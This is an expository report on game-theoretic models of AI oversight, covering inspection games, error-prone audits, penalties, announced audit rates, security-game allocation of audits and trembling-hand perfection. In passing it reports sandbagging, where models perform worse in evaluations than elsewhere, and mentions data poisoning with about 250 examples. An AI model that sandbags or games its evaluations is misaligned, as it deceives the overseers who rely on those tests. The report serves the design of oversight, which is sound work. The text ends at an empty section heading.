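# Equilibria of AI oversight when developers' behaviour is observed imperfectly

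## What an oversight game is and how observation can fail

In AI oversight, a regulator, an outside auditor, a user, a rival laboratory or another state checks the companies that build AI systems. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, suits the subject because each side responds to the other. A company takes more care if it expects a check, and a regulator checks more if it expects carelessness. In this report, the developer is the company or laboratory that trains and deploys an AI system, and the overseer is whoever responds to its conduct.

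Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts at such models to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of arms inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how theorists later applied the approach to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which the inspector's data are uncertain and also come from someone who knows about the test and can plan around it.

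### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In the simplest version, the developer chooses between careful and hasty safety work, and the overseer chooses whether to inspect. In other versions, the overseer decides whether to approve a release or whether to punish. A payoff is a number that measures an outcome's worth to a player, costs included. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses four quantities: the gain g from an undetected violation, a punishment p larger than that gain, the cost k of an inspection, and a reward r, larger than k, for catching a violation. The table below uses the illustrative values g = 4, p = 10, k = 1 and r = 5, which do not come from any study. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

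| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works carefully | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer works hastily | −6, 4 | 4, 0 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other does. If the overseer inspects, the developer's best response is to work carefully (a payoff of 0 rather than −6). If the overseer doesn't inspect, the developer's best response is to work hastily (4 rather than 0). The overseer wants to inspect a hasty developer and to save the cost of inspecting a careful one. So in every cell of the table, one player would gain by switching actions. This means no cell is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone.

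The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses among its actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose the overseer inspects with probability y. The developer's average payoff is then 4 − 10y from haste and 0 from care, so it is indifferent at y = 0.4. Suppose the developer is hasty with probability x. Inspecting then gives the overseer 5x − 1 on average, which equals the 0 from staying away when x = 0.2. At those two values, neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour. In symbols, the overseer inspects with probability g/p and the developer violates with probability k/r. This can describe real behaviour even if nobody deliberately randomises. If developers differ in costs that the overseer cannot see, each may be sure of its own choice while the overseer faces a one-in-five chance of haste.

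In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability depends only on the other's payoffs, so doubling the punishment to 20 halves the rate of inspection and leaves the rate of haste unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies an inspection game to the auditing of AI systems, reviews laboratory experiments on this point. Higher punishment did reduce inspection, as predicted, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. This is a reason to use such equilibria to understand the direction of the incentives, and to be wary of the exact frequencies.

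In the table, an inspection always reveals the truth. Other models have no inspection at all. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) have a regulator set a minimum safety level for the developer of a general-purpose AI model, for the specialist firms that adapt it, or for both. They model the "strict penalties" for falling short as a limit that no firm can cross. They prove that a weak minimum for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the general-purpose developer leaves the safety work to them, while well-chosen minimums for both can benefit the developer and the specialists alike. These results assume that the regulator sees and punishes every shortfall.

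### Four ways observation fails

In practice, overseers mostly see a signal that stands in for the developer's action, such as a test result or a report. Observation is imperfect when tests are error-prone, information arrives late, checks happen only sometimes, or the developer can influence the measurement.

An error-prone test can raise an alarm when the inspected party kept the rules, or fail to raise one when the party broke them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) adopts these two kinds of error from statistics. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when the developer complied. The detection rate, d, is the probability of an alarm when the developer committed a violation. A test with d = α is worthless because an alarm is equally likely whether or not the developer complied. Lowering the threshold for an alarm tends to raise both rates, so the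 overseer catches more violations but also accuses more innocent developers. At the extremes, a test that never raises an alarm has α = d = 0, and one that always does has α = d = 1.

How far should an alarm move the overseer's belief? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the overseer starts with a 20% belief that the work was hasty, and that the test has d = 0.8 and α = 0.1. Then

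P(hasty, given an alarm) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

The alarm raises the overseer's belief that the developer misbehaved from one in five to two in three, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the developer did nothing wrong. A clean result would lower the belief to about 5%. The starting belief matters as much as the test. If the overseer had started at 2%, the same alarm would have raised its belief only to about 14%. In a game, the starting belief cannot be set independently, because it has to match the developer's strategy, which in turn depends on how the overseer responds to alarms.

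For AI systems, these rates are poorly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges current evaluation methods unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave, and adds that tests before deployment cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. A clean result can still be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a clean run on a set of adversarial prompts with a single reproduced failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. At low enough harm rates, the single failure provides more evidence, because a dangerous system could then easily get through 520 prompts without causing harm.

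Delay is a separate problem, because a perfectly accurate signal can still arrive too late to inform a decision. Avenhaus models a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to uncover any violation, so less intensive checks during the year serve only to uncover it sooner. The violator's profit grows with the time until detection, so certain detection isn't enough by itself to deter violations. If a developer gains 1 a month by rushing and loses 6 when discovered (again, invented numbers), it profits whenever discovery takes longer than six months.

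Some laws build in a delay before regulators learn what developers have done. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared American and European rules as of January 2026. California's SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York's RAISE Act gave them 72 hours. For systems that developers use internally, both laws relied on quarterly summaries, and neither specified which changes to a system would call for an update between summaries.

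Overseers with limited budgets also leave some things unchecked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32. Over three annual audits it rises to 0.686, if the fault persists and the auditor draws a fresh sample each time. Incomplete coverage lowers the chance of detection much as a weak test does, but the auditor knows which 12 controls it skipped and cannot tell a fault the test missed from a clean result.

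Partial checks also depend on surprise. Avenhaus applied the inspection game to ticket control on Munich's public transport. In his model, the equilibrium frequency of checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the city's actual figures were close to that. Inspectors break even in the model, but in Munich they brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason he gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before the check begins.

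Developers can influence some of the measures used to judge them. If a model's training data contain the questions of a safety test, a good score is weak evidence of the care that went into the model, and an outsider needs to know about the overlap to discount the score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found none that adequately reports this overlap. A developer may also withhold information altogether. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so, although several small open-source teams had. The tested system can also distort the result. The *International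 AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

In a model, this kind of influence means α and d are no longer fixed properties of the test. The developer can put effort into safety or into the score, and it has more incentive to work on the score when the overseer relies on it more heavily.

### Noise and trembles

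Suppose a developer meant to work carefully and the overseer's test raises an alarm. Perhaps the work was careful and the test misfired. Or perhaps an engineer shipped the wrong version, the work that went out really was deficient, and the test was right. A misfiring test is noise, an error in what the overseer sees. Shipping the wrong version is what game theorists call a tremble, a small probability that a player takes an action it did not intend. Avenhaus has an everyday case of a tremble in the Munich passenger who owns a monthly ticket and has left it at home. (Adding such passengers, he reports, does not change the results of the ticket game much.)

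An alarm supports different conclusions depending on whether developers can slip or only the test can err. Suppose d = 0.8 and α = 0.1 as before, and the overseer is certain that the developer intends careful work. If developers never slip, the overseer's starting belief in haste is zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it there however often the alarm sounds, so the overseer has to treat every alarm as false. If developers slip 1% of the time, one alarm raises the belief that the work was deficient from 1% to about 7.5%.

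Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, separated two kinds of error in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round although both do better if both cooperate. A player makes the wrong move by accident with probability ε and misperceives the other's move with probability δ. A player that always defects ignores the other's moves, so misperception cannot change its behaviour, and it cooperates only by accident, with probability ε. A player that copies the other's last move is affected by both errors. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperates again with probability 1 − δ − ε(1 − 2δ), where the factor (1 − 2δ) accounts for cases in which a misperception and a wrong move cancel out. With both error rates at 5%, this probability is 0.905.

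When Ioannou let a population of such strategies evolve on a computer, errors of perception reduced their payoffs more than errors of execution did. That ranking may not hold for a regulator and a laboratory, because their positions are far from symmetrical. In general, though, noise in observation changes what a player does only if the player acts on the signal, while a tremble, or error of execution, changes what happens whether or not anyone is watching. The difference also matters for refinements, the extra conditions that discard some Nash equilibria as implausible. Trembling-hand perfection, the best-known refinement built on trembles, assumes a small tremble in every action and lets it shrink to zero, whereas an observation error such as a 10% false-alarm rate stays fixed.

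### Training and deployment

A developer decides how to train a system and later whether to deploy it, and outsiders can observe the second decision much more easily than the first. Training decisions include the choice of data, the amount of computing power and the time spent on safety work. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the topics companies were most opaque about, and the average score on their transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The 2025 edition changed its indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall, but scores also fell for most of the companies included in both years.) A public release is hard to hide. Kwon and Casper note that it is followed by user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors.

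An overseer sees whether a release took place, so it can tie approval or punishment directly to the release. It has to infer what happened in the training behind the release, and α and d matter mainly for that inference.

Internal deployment complicates this division. A company can use a finished system internally, for instance for AI research, without releasing it. Kwon and Casper point out that such use produces none of the outside signals of a public release, and that a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provided for enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. For an overseer, internal deployment therefore resembles training more than release. It may well become more common. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the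 question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the systems they run internally. Such reports would give the overseer a signal where it now has almost none, although the developer would write them.

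## An audit before deployment with an error-prone test

A developer has finished training a system and wants to release it. The developer may have done the safety work properly or skipped part of it, and the overseer can pay for an audit before the release. The choices are the same as in the simple inspection game, but the audit is now a test with detection rate d and false-alarm rate α.

Skipping the work saves the developer g. The developer pays F after any alarm, whether or not it is correct; F could be a fine or the cost of a blocked release. The overseer pays k for an audit, gains B by catching a violation and loses A by accusing a compliant developer. The average payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first.

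| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −αF, −k − αA | 0, 0 |
| Developer violates | g − dF, dB − k | g, 0 |

### The equilibrium rates

Let p be the probability of an audit and q the probability of a violation. Violating gives the developer g − pdF on average, and complying gives it −pαF. The two are equal at

p* = g / [F(d − α)].

The overseer gets 0 if it stays away and q·dB − (1 − q)·αA − k if it audits. These are equal at

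q* = (k + αA) / (dB + αA).

The developer's incentive to comply depends on d − α, the extra chance of a penalty that a violation brings. A false alarm weakens deterrence as much as a missed violation does, because a developer that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Economists who study courts reached the same conclusion about wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, as recounted in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015).

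For illustration, take g = 2, F = 10, k = 1, B = 5 and A = 2. (All the numerical examples in this game are invented.)

| Test | d | α | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Poor | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

For the poor test, the formula gives an audit rate of 1.33, which is impossible. Even if an audit is certain, a violator expects 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and a compliant developer expects −1, so the developer violates. The overseer still gains slightly (0.25) from auditing a developer that is certain to violate, so it always audits. A penalty above 13.3 would restore the mixed equilibrium but wouldn't reduce violations much. At F = 20 the violation rate is still 0.83, because the overseer gains from an audit this weak only when violations are common.

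With the fair test, if an alarm blocks the release, an unsafe system gets through when the developer violated and no alarm sounded. This happens with probability 0.375 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.285, compared with 0.16 under the perfect test. In equilibrium the developer also loses αg/(d − α) = 0.4 on average relative to an unaudited developer that complies, and this loss doesn't depend on F. False alarms therefore deter the developer from training at all when a careful project is worth less than 0.4 to it.

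This equilibrium is unique and gives every action a positive probability, so trembling-hand perfection cannot narrow it. It is less certain that players would reach it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* derives an equilibrium of the same form for two AI models, one solving problems and the other auditing the answers, with a penalty for false positives. Players who adjust gradually do not, in general, converge to that equilibrium, and the paper's remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training. A regulator and a laboratory that revise their behaviour from year to year might likewise circle around 0.40 and 0.375 without settling there.

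### The paradox of penalties

As in the simple game, doubling the penalty halves the audit rate, here from 0.40 to 0.20, and leaves the violation rate at 0.375. If the audit rate stayed at 0.40, the higher penalty would make every developer comply. Audits would then find no violations, and the overseer would audit less until developers gained from violating again. Reducing violations requires making auditing more attractive to the overseer. Halving the cost of an audit, for instance, lowers the violation rate q* to about 0.22.

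The result also depends on B and A staying fixed when F changes. If the overseer keeps the fines and B doubles along with F, the violation rate falls to 0.19. If instead the overseer minds a false accusation more when the penalty is harsher, and A doubles with F, the violation rate rises to 0.41.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a potential thief and received a reward if that person had stolen. Inspections always showed correctly whether the person had stolen. Each participant made 15 decisions under a low penalty and 15 under a high one, and half of the participants faced the high penalty first. In equilibrium, the higher penalty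 should have cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and left the theft rate at 50%.

Inspections fell by less than the theory predicts, and theft fell too. In the statistical analysis, the penalty had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection. Under the high penalty, people inspected more and stole less than the theory predicts, and under the low penalty the reverse was true. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), an earlier analysis of an experiment with this design, found that people learn only slowly in such situations.

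The game's matching prediction for inspectors is that a larger reward will reduce crime but leave inspections unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Crime fell as predicted, but inspections rose. In both cases people responded to the other side's incentives, as the equilibrium requires, but also to their own, which it rules out.

Bonuses have also had mixed results. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) tested a version of the game in which theory predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses for compliant people encourage violations. The fines did deter violations, but the effect of the bonuses was much weaker than predicted.

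Only the experiment by Feess and colleagues had false alarms. One participant could take money set aside for charity, and the money could also disappear by chance. A second participant saw only whether it was gone and decided whether to punish. Here, d was 1 and α was the probability of a chance loss. A larger fine made people significantly less willing to punish, but only when the money could have been lost by chance. Uncertainty also increased theft, even after both sides had taken the other's behaviour into account. These results support the version of the game in which A grows with F, and they suggest that very large penalties for AI developers are poorly suited to unreliable tests.

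These results may not fully carry over to regulators and laboratories. Rauhut and Junker argue that punishment deters because people don't reason strategically enough to reach the equilibrium. A company with lawyers and economists may come closer to it than anonymous participants with 30 rounds to learn, and harsher penalties would then deter it less than they deterred the Leipzig participants. However, a regulator may have a fixed budget and staff that it can't easily cut when violations become rare. If the audit rate stays the same, the paradox disappears and harsher penalties do reduce violations.

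### Announcing the audit rate

An overseer that can fix its audit rate in advance plays a different game, which the literature calls inspector leadership. The overseer announces an audit probability, the developer sees it and responds, and the overseer must then carry out the announced policy even if it would rather not. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) traces the idea to work by the game theorist Michael Maschler in 1966.

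If the overseer uses the fair test and announces an audit rate just above 0.40, the developer does strictly better by complying. The violation rate drops from 0.375 to zero, although the overseer audits about as often as before.

But the false-alarm rate α is still 0.1, so about 4% of developers (0.4 × 0.1) now face an alarm, and every alarm is false. The overseer knows this because its policy has made everyone comply, yet it still has to collect the penalty. If developers expected forgiveness, they would all violate. So the overseer must commit both to auditing developers it believes to be compliant and to punishing them after alarms it believes to be mistaken. The punishment looks much harder to sustain in a legal system that lets the accused argue their innocence, since a developer could argue that everyone complies in equilibrium and the alarm must therefore be false.

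A follow-up investigation would lower the audit rate needed for deterrence if it reduced the loss to wrongly accused developers. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspected party loses less from a false alarm than from a detected violation. If the investigation cut a wrongly accused developer's loss from 10 to 2, while violators still lost 10, the required audit rate would fall from 0.40 to about 0.34. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms, so a developer has reason to cooperate with such an investigation.

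Commitment doesn't always benefit the overseer. Suppose each violation does harm H to the overseer, whether or not it is audited or caught. This harm leaves p* and q* unchanged. If the overseer commits to an audit rate just above p*, it loses about p*(k + αA) = 0.48 to audits and false accusations and suffers no violations. In the mixed equilibrium it loses q*H = 0.375H, so commitment to deterrence is better if H is greater than 1.28. An overseer with a smaller H would prefer to announce a rate slightly below 0.40, let every developer violate and collect the reward for catching some of them. This is a reason to be careful about how auditors are paid.

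The paradox of penalties also disappears under commitment. Doubling F still halves the audit rate, but the overseer saves half its costs and the developer keeps complying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a model in which people may misreport their circumstances to claim a benefit and an audit always reveals the truth. If the authority commits to its audit probabilities, higher penalties or cheaper audits never make it worse off.

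Setting the audit rate "just above" p* raises a technical difficulty. At exactly p*, the developer is indifferent and might violate. Any higher rate deters it, but a slightly lower rate still above p* would do so with fewer audits, so there is no best rate. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the authority, and show that an exact optimum may then not exist, although policies can come arbitrarily close. In Avenhaus and Okada's equilibrium, the inspected party complies when indifferent, which removes the problem.

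In practice the overseer would want a larger margin, because it doesn't know g exactly. If skipping the work is worth 2.2 to the developer, the break-even rate is 0.44, and the developer will certainly skip it if the announced rate is 0.41. Auditing half of all releases would cover any g up to 2.5 and cost the overseer 0.60 instead of 0.48. That seems a small increase when the alternative is no deterrence.

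Von Stengel's own model has many periods and a limited number of inspections, and the inspected party can count how many remain. The inspected party may plan several violations with different rewards, and an inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. The inspector's best probabilities do not depend on the planned number of violations or their rewards, so the inspector can follow them without knowing what it has already missed. With three inspections to spread over twelve months, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 67/299, or about 22%. If the inspector commits to the schedule, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. After the last inspection, violations can no longer be caught, so an AI auditor with an annual quota would benefit from concealing how many inspections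 remain.

### Where to set the alarm

Many tests produce a score, and the overseer decides which scores trigger an alarm. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the inspected party behaved legally, the alternative is that it committed a violation, and an alarm rejects the null. Researchers often fix α by convention, say at 5%, and look for the test with the highest d, but an inspector has to consider how the inspected party will respond to the choice of α.

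One of the two models they solve is nuclear material accounting. A plant handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, and inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what remains. Measurements are never exact, so the amounts don't match perfectly even when nothing has been stolen. A shortfall may be measurement error or theft, and the inspector has to decide how large it must be to justify an alarm.

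Avenhaus and Okada set out the calculation for an announced test. The operator of the plant wants to divert a fixed total amount and may take it all at once or spread it over several periods. For each value of α, the inspector looks for the test that performs best against whichever diversion plan is hardest to detect. This gives a highest achievable detection rate d(α) for each false-alarm rate. The inspector then chooses the α that makes the operator indifferent between violating and complying. In the notation used here, with a certain audit and the same penalty after every alarm, the condition is

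d(α) − α = g/F.

The temptation and the penalty therefore determine the false-alarm rate, and there is no special reason to use the conventional 5%. If the timing of an alarm doesn't matter to either side, only the overall values of α and d matter, and the inspector loses nothing by waiting for all the data before deciding. Avenhaus and Okada show that if early detection matters and the inspections continue indefinitely, the inspector can, under suitable assumptions, judge a test by its average run lengths, which are the average times until an alarm under legal and under illegal behaviour.

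In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Okada observes that the best way to detect a violation quickly depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but a plan to deter violations also requires "political parameters", meaning what each side gains and loses. For an AI audit, an overseer would have to estimate what a developer saves by skipping safety work, which the developer has a strong incentive to understate.

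When audits are costly, the overseer can also trade off the alarm threshold against the number of audits. Suppose the scores of careful and hasty work follow bell curves of equal width, centred about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold with α = 0.1 then gives d = 0.6, as in the fair test. The table compares this threshold with a stricter and a looser standard for raising an alarm, again using the invented payoffs.

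| α | d | Audit rate that deters | Overseer's cost with commitment | Violation rate without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

If the overseer demands very strong evidence, only about 1% of compliant developers face an alarm, but the overseer has to audit almost every developer. Without commitment, nearly all developers violate. Under the loosest standard, the overseer needs slightly fewer audits than under the middle one but accuses 11% of compliant developers instead of 4%.

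The relevant d is the detection rate for the shortcut that is hardest to detect. A developer that knows the test can skip the work the test measures worst, so a detection rate estimated from typical failures will be too high.

### Audits as security games

A real overseer has more things to check than its staff can cover. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning AI audits with Stackelberg security games, a form of inspector leadership with many targets. A defender commits to an allocation of its resources, which may be random, and an attacker observes the allocation and picks a target. The US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such models to schedule patrols.

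Suppose an auditor can review an AI model in only one field of use, and an undetected failure would do harm worth 6 in medicine, 3 in law and 2 in coding. A detected failure does no harm, and an attacker chooses the field that maximises expected harm. If a review catches every failure, always reviewing medicine lets the attacker do harm of 3 in law, and reviewing each field a third of the time allows expected harm of 4 in medicine. The best allocation reviews medicine with probability 2/3, law with probability 1/3 and coding never, which holds the expected harm to 2 whichever field the attacker chooses. If a review catches only 60% of failures, the auditor has to concentrate more on medicine, the most dangerous field. The best probabilities become 8/9 for medicine and 1/9 for law, and the expected harm rises to 2.8.

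Kim and colleagues sketch three applications. In training, the attacker corrupts some of the data or human feedback a model learns from, and the defender decides which items to recheck. They cite evidence that about 250 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed, even as models and datasets grow. An auditor who reads one document in 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of drawing any of 250 such documents, so the defender needs to focus its checks on the most influential data and on annotators who behave oddly. In evaluation, the defender divides human and AI reviewers among fields of use, as in the example. In deployment, it decides which model should handle which task, given that failures are most likely where protection is weakest.

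The players differ from those in the single audit. The attacker may be a dishonest annotator, a malicious user or the worst possible case, and the defender is often the developer. The framework could also describe a regulator facing a developer that chooses where to cut corners. But that developer may decide not to cut any, so the model must allow for deterrence as well as damage.

The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments. One open problem it raises is estimating the payoffs, which requires knowing how much harm each piece of corrupted data would cause. Another is that human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and no common framework yet represents them all as the defender's resources. In practice each reviewer would have its own d and α, and the auditor would know neither very well.

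A Stackelberg game assumes that the attacker sees the defender's policy. Kim and colleagues concede that full observation is unrealistic for AI audits, although an attacker can often learn part of the policy, such as which annotators or samples tend to get a second check. They defend the assumption as cautious because a policy that works when part of it leaks should also work when less of it leaks. They conclude that audits must be random or varied, because an attacker can exploit a fixed pattern after learning only a little about it.

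The assumption is cautious when the overseer faces an attacker who will strike somewhere regardless, but less clearly cautious when the overseer hopes to deter a developer, because deterrence works only if the developer knows how likely an audit is. Suppose the overseer audits half of all releases, above the break-even rate of 0.40, and doesn't publish the figure. A developer that estimates the rate from its peers' last ten releases has a 38% chance of seeing four or fewer audits. It would then estimate the rate at 0.40 or below and might skip the safety work. With a hundred releases, the chance of such an underestimate falls to about 3%.

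If developers learn which releases the overseer will audit, the effect is the opposite. Suppose the announced audit rate is just above 0.40 and a quarter of developers find out in advance whether their release will be audited. About 60% of these developers will not be audited and can safely violate, so roughly 15% of all developers do. The overseer should therefore publish the rate but keep the list of releases it will audit secret.

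## Trembling-hand perfection and related refinements

The audit game has only one equilibrium, but other oversight games have several, some of which depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose a developer decides whether to release a system. If it holds back, it gets 1 and the regulator gets 3. If it releases the system, the regulator can accept the release on conditions, which gives the developer 3 and the regulator 1, or impose a ban so damaging that both get 0. (The story is only an illustration; van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) uses the same payoffs for an abstract game.) If the regulator plans a ban, the developer's best response is to hold back. The regulator then never has to impose the ban, so planning it doesn't lower the regulator's payoff, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the developer did release the system, the regulator would prefer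 1 to 0 and accept the release, so the developer has no good reason to believe the threat.

### Subgame perfection

A subgame is a part of a game that the players can treat as a game of its own, starting where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. The regulator's choice after a release is a subgame, and a ban is not a best response there, so only the equilibrium in which the developer releases and the regulator accepts is subgame perfect.

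Some threats that fail this check are still believable. Van Damme recounts the chain store paradox, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. In regulatory terms, suppose the same regulator faces 20 developers in turn. It would accept the last release, since there are no later developers to deter. The 19th developer can work this out and has no ban to fear either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Yet most people would expect the regulator to ban a few early releases to deter the rest. Later models support this intuition by adding a tiny probability that the regulator prefers banning, which gives it a reputation to protect. So an overseer that expects many releases can make credible threats that would be empty in a single encounter.

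Subgame perfection is of little use when observation is imperfect. An overseer that sees only a test result doesn't know whether the developer complied, so no subgame begins at the overseer's decision. If the game has no smaller subgames, every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The number of subgames also depends on how the game is represented. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) represent games as causal diagrams, which often have more subgames than the usual game tree, so subgame perfection can rule out more empty threats.

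### Selten's definition

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a condition that doesn't depend on subgames. He assumed that players sometimes make mistakes, so that every part of the game can be reached, and then let the probability of mistakes approach zero.

The definition starts from a perturbed game. An information set is a point at which a player has to choose, together with any other points that the player cannot tell apart from it. At each information set, the player has a small probability ε of what van Damme calls "momentary insanity". Some unspecified mechanism then picks the action, and every available action c has a positive probability σ(c). If the player intended to choose c with probability s(c), the actual probability is

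(1 − ε)·s(c) + ε·σ(c).

Suppose a developer intends to comply but slips with probability ε = 0.02, and a slip is equally likely to result in compliance or violation. The developer then violates 1% of the time. Slips are independent of one another, and ε doesn't depend on what the player intended.

In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player intends the best available action at every information set, given that everyone may slip, including the player itself at later moves. If equilibria of the perturbed games converge to a strategy profile of the original game as all the values of ε shrink to zero, that profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

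An equilibrium is perfect if it survives at least one suitable sequence of shrinking trembles, so it can qualify because of one rather peculiar pattern of mistakes even if it would not survive others. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium, and that every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect. If the definition required survival under every sequence of trembles, some games would have no perfect equilibrium.

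Perfection is easier to check when two players each choose once and simultaneously. Van Damme shows that the perfect equilibria of such games are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares trembling-hand perfection with the robustness that researchers want in an AI agent's policy when the agent sometimes executes the wrong action. He classes this as a structural analogy, the weakest of his three kinds of correspondence, so a policy trained with such errors need not be part of a perfect equilibrium.

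### Free and costly inspection

Suppose that inspection is free and always reveals the truth. The developer gains nothing from a violation and loses 1 if the overseer inspects. The overseer loses 5 from a violation it misses and 1 from a violation it finds. These payoffs are invented. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
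| Developer violates | −1, −1 | 0, −5 |

If the developer complies, the overseer gets 0 whatever it does. If the overseer inspects with probability y, the developer gets 0 from complying and −y from violating, so it has no reason to switch. Compliance is therefore a Nash equilibrium with any inspection rate from 0 to 1, even when the overseer never inspects.

If the developer violates by accident with probability ε, the overseer gets −ε from inspecting and −5ε from not inspecting, so inspecting is better by 4ε. This advantage is positive for any ε > 0, so the overseer inspects as often as its own trembles allow, and with certainty in the limit. Compliance with certain inspection is therefore the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. The shortcut gives the same answer, because not inspecting is weakly dominated.

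This result reverses if each inspection has a cost k > 0. The overseer then gains 4ε − k from inspecting a developer that intends to comply, so it inspects only if 4ε > k. With k = 0.2, the developer would have to slip more than 5% of the time for inspection to be worthwhile. As the trembles vanish, 4ε eventually falls below any fixed k, so perfection selects the equilibrium in which the overseer never inspects.

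The developer still complies in this equilibrium, but only because of the trembles. Without them, a developer that faces no inspections is indifferent, and with k = 0.2 any violation rate up to 5% is part of a Nash equilibrium. With trembles, the overseer occasionally inspects by accident, which makes compliance strictly better. But if an unseen violation is worth 0.1 to the developer instead of 0, the only equilibrium is mixed, as in the audit game: the developer violates 5% of the time and the overseer inspects about 9% of the time. As this gain shrinks towards zero, so does the inspection rate, but the violation rate stays at 5%. The model therefore predicts full compliance when very small trembles are added, but 5% violations when a very small gain from unseen violations is added. The second prediction is the safer guide, since real developers usually save something by cutting corners.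 When inspection is free, the same gain makes no difference, and perfection still selects the equilibrium in which the overseer always inspects.

In the costly game, a developer that actually slips 1% of the time justifies any inspection that costs less than 0.04. This reason to inspect disappears under trembling-hand perfection, because the probability of a slip goes to zero while the cost of inspection stays fixed. An overseer that worries about real accidents therefore has to model them at their actual rate, along with the errors of its tests.

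### Sequential, proper and quasi-perfect equilibrium

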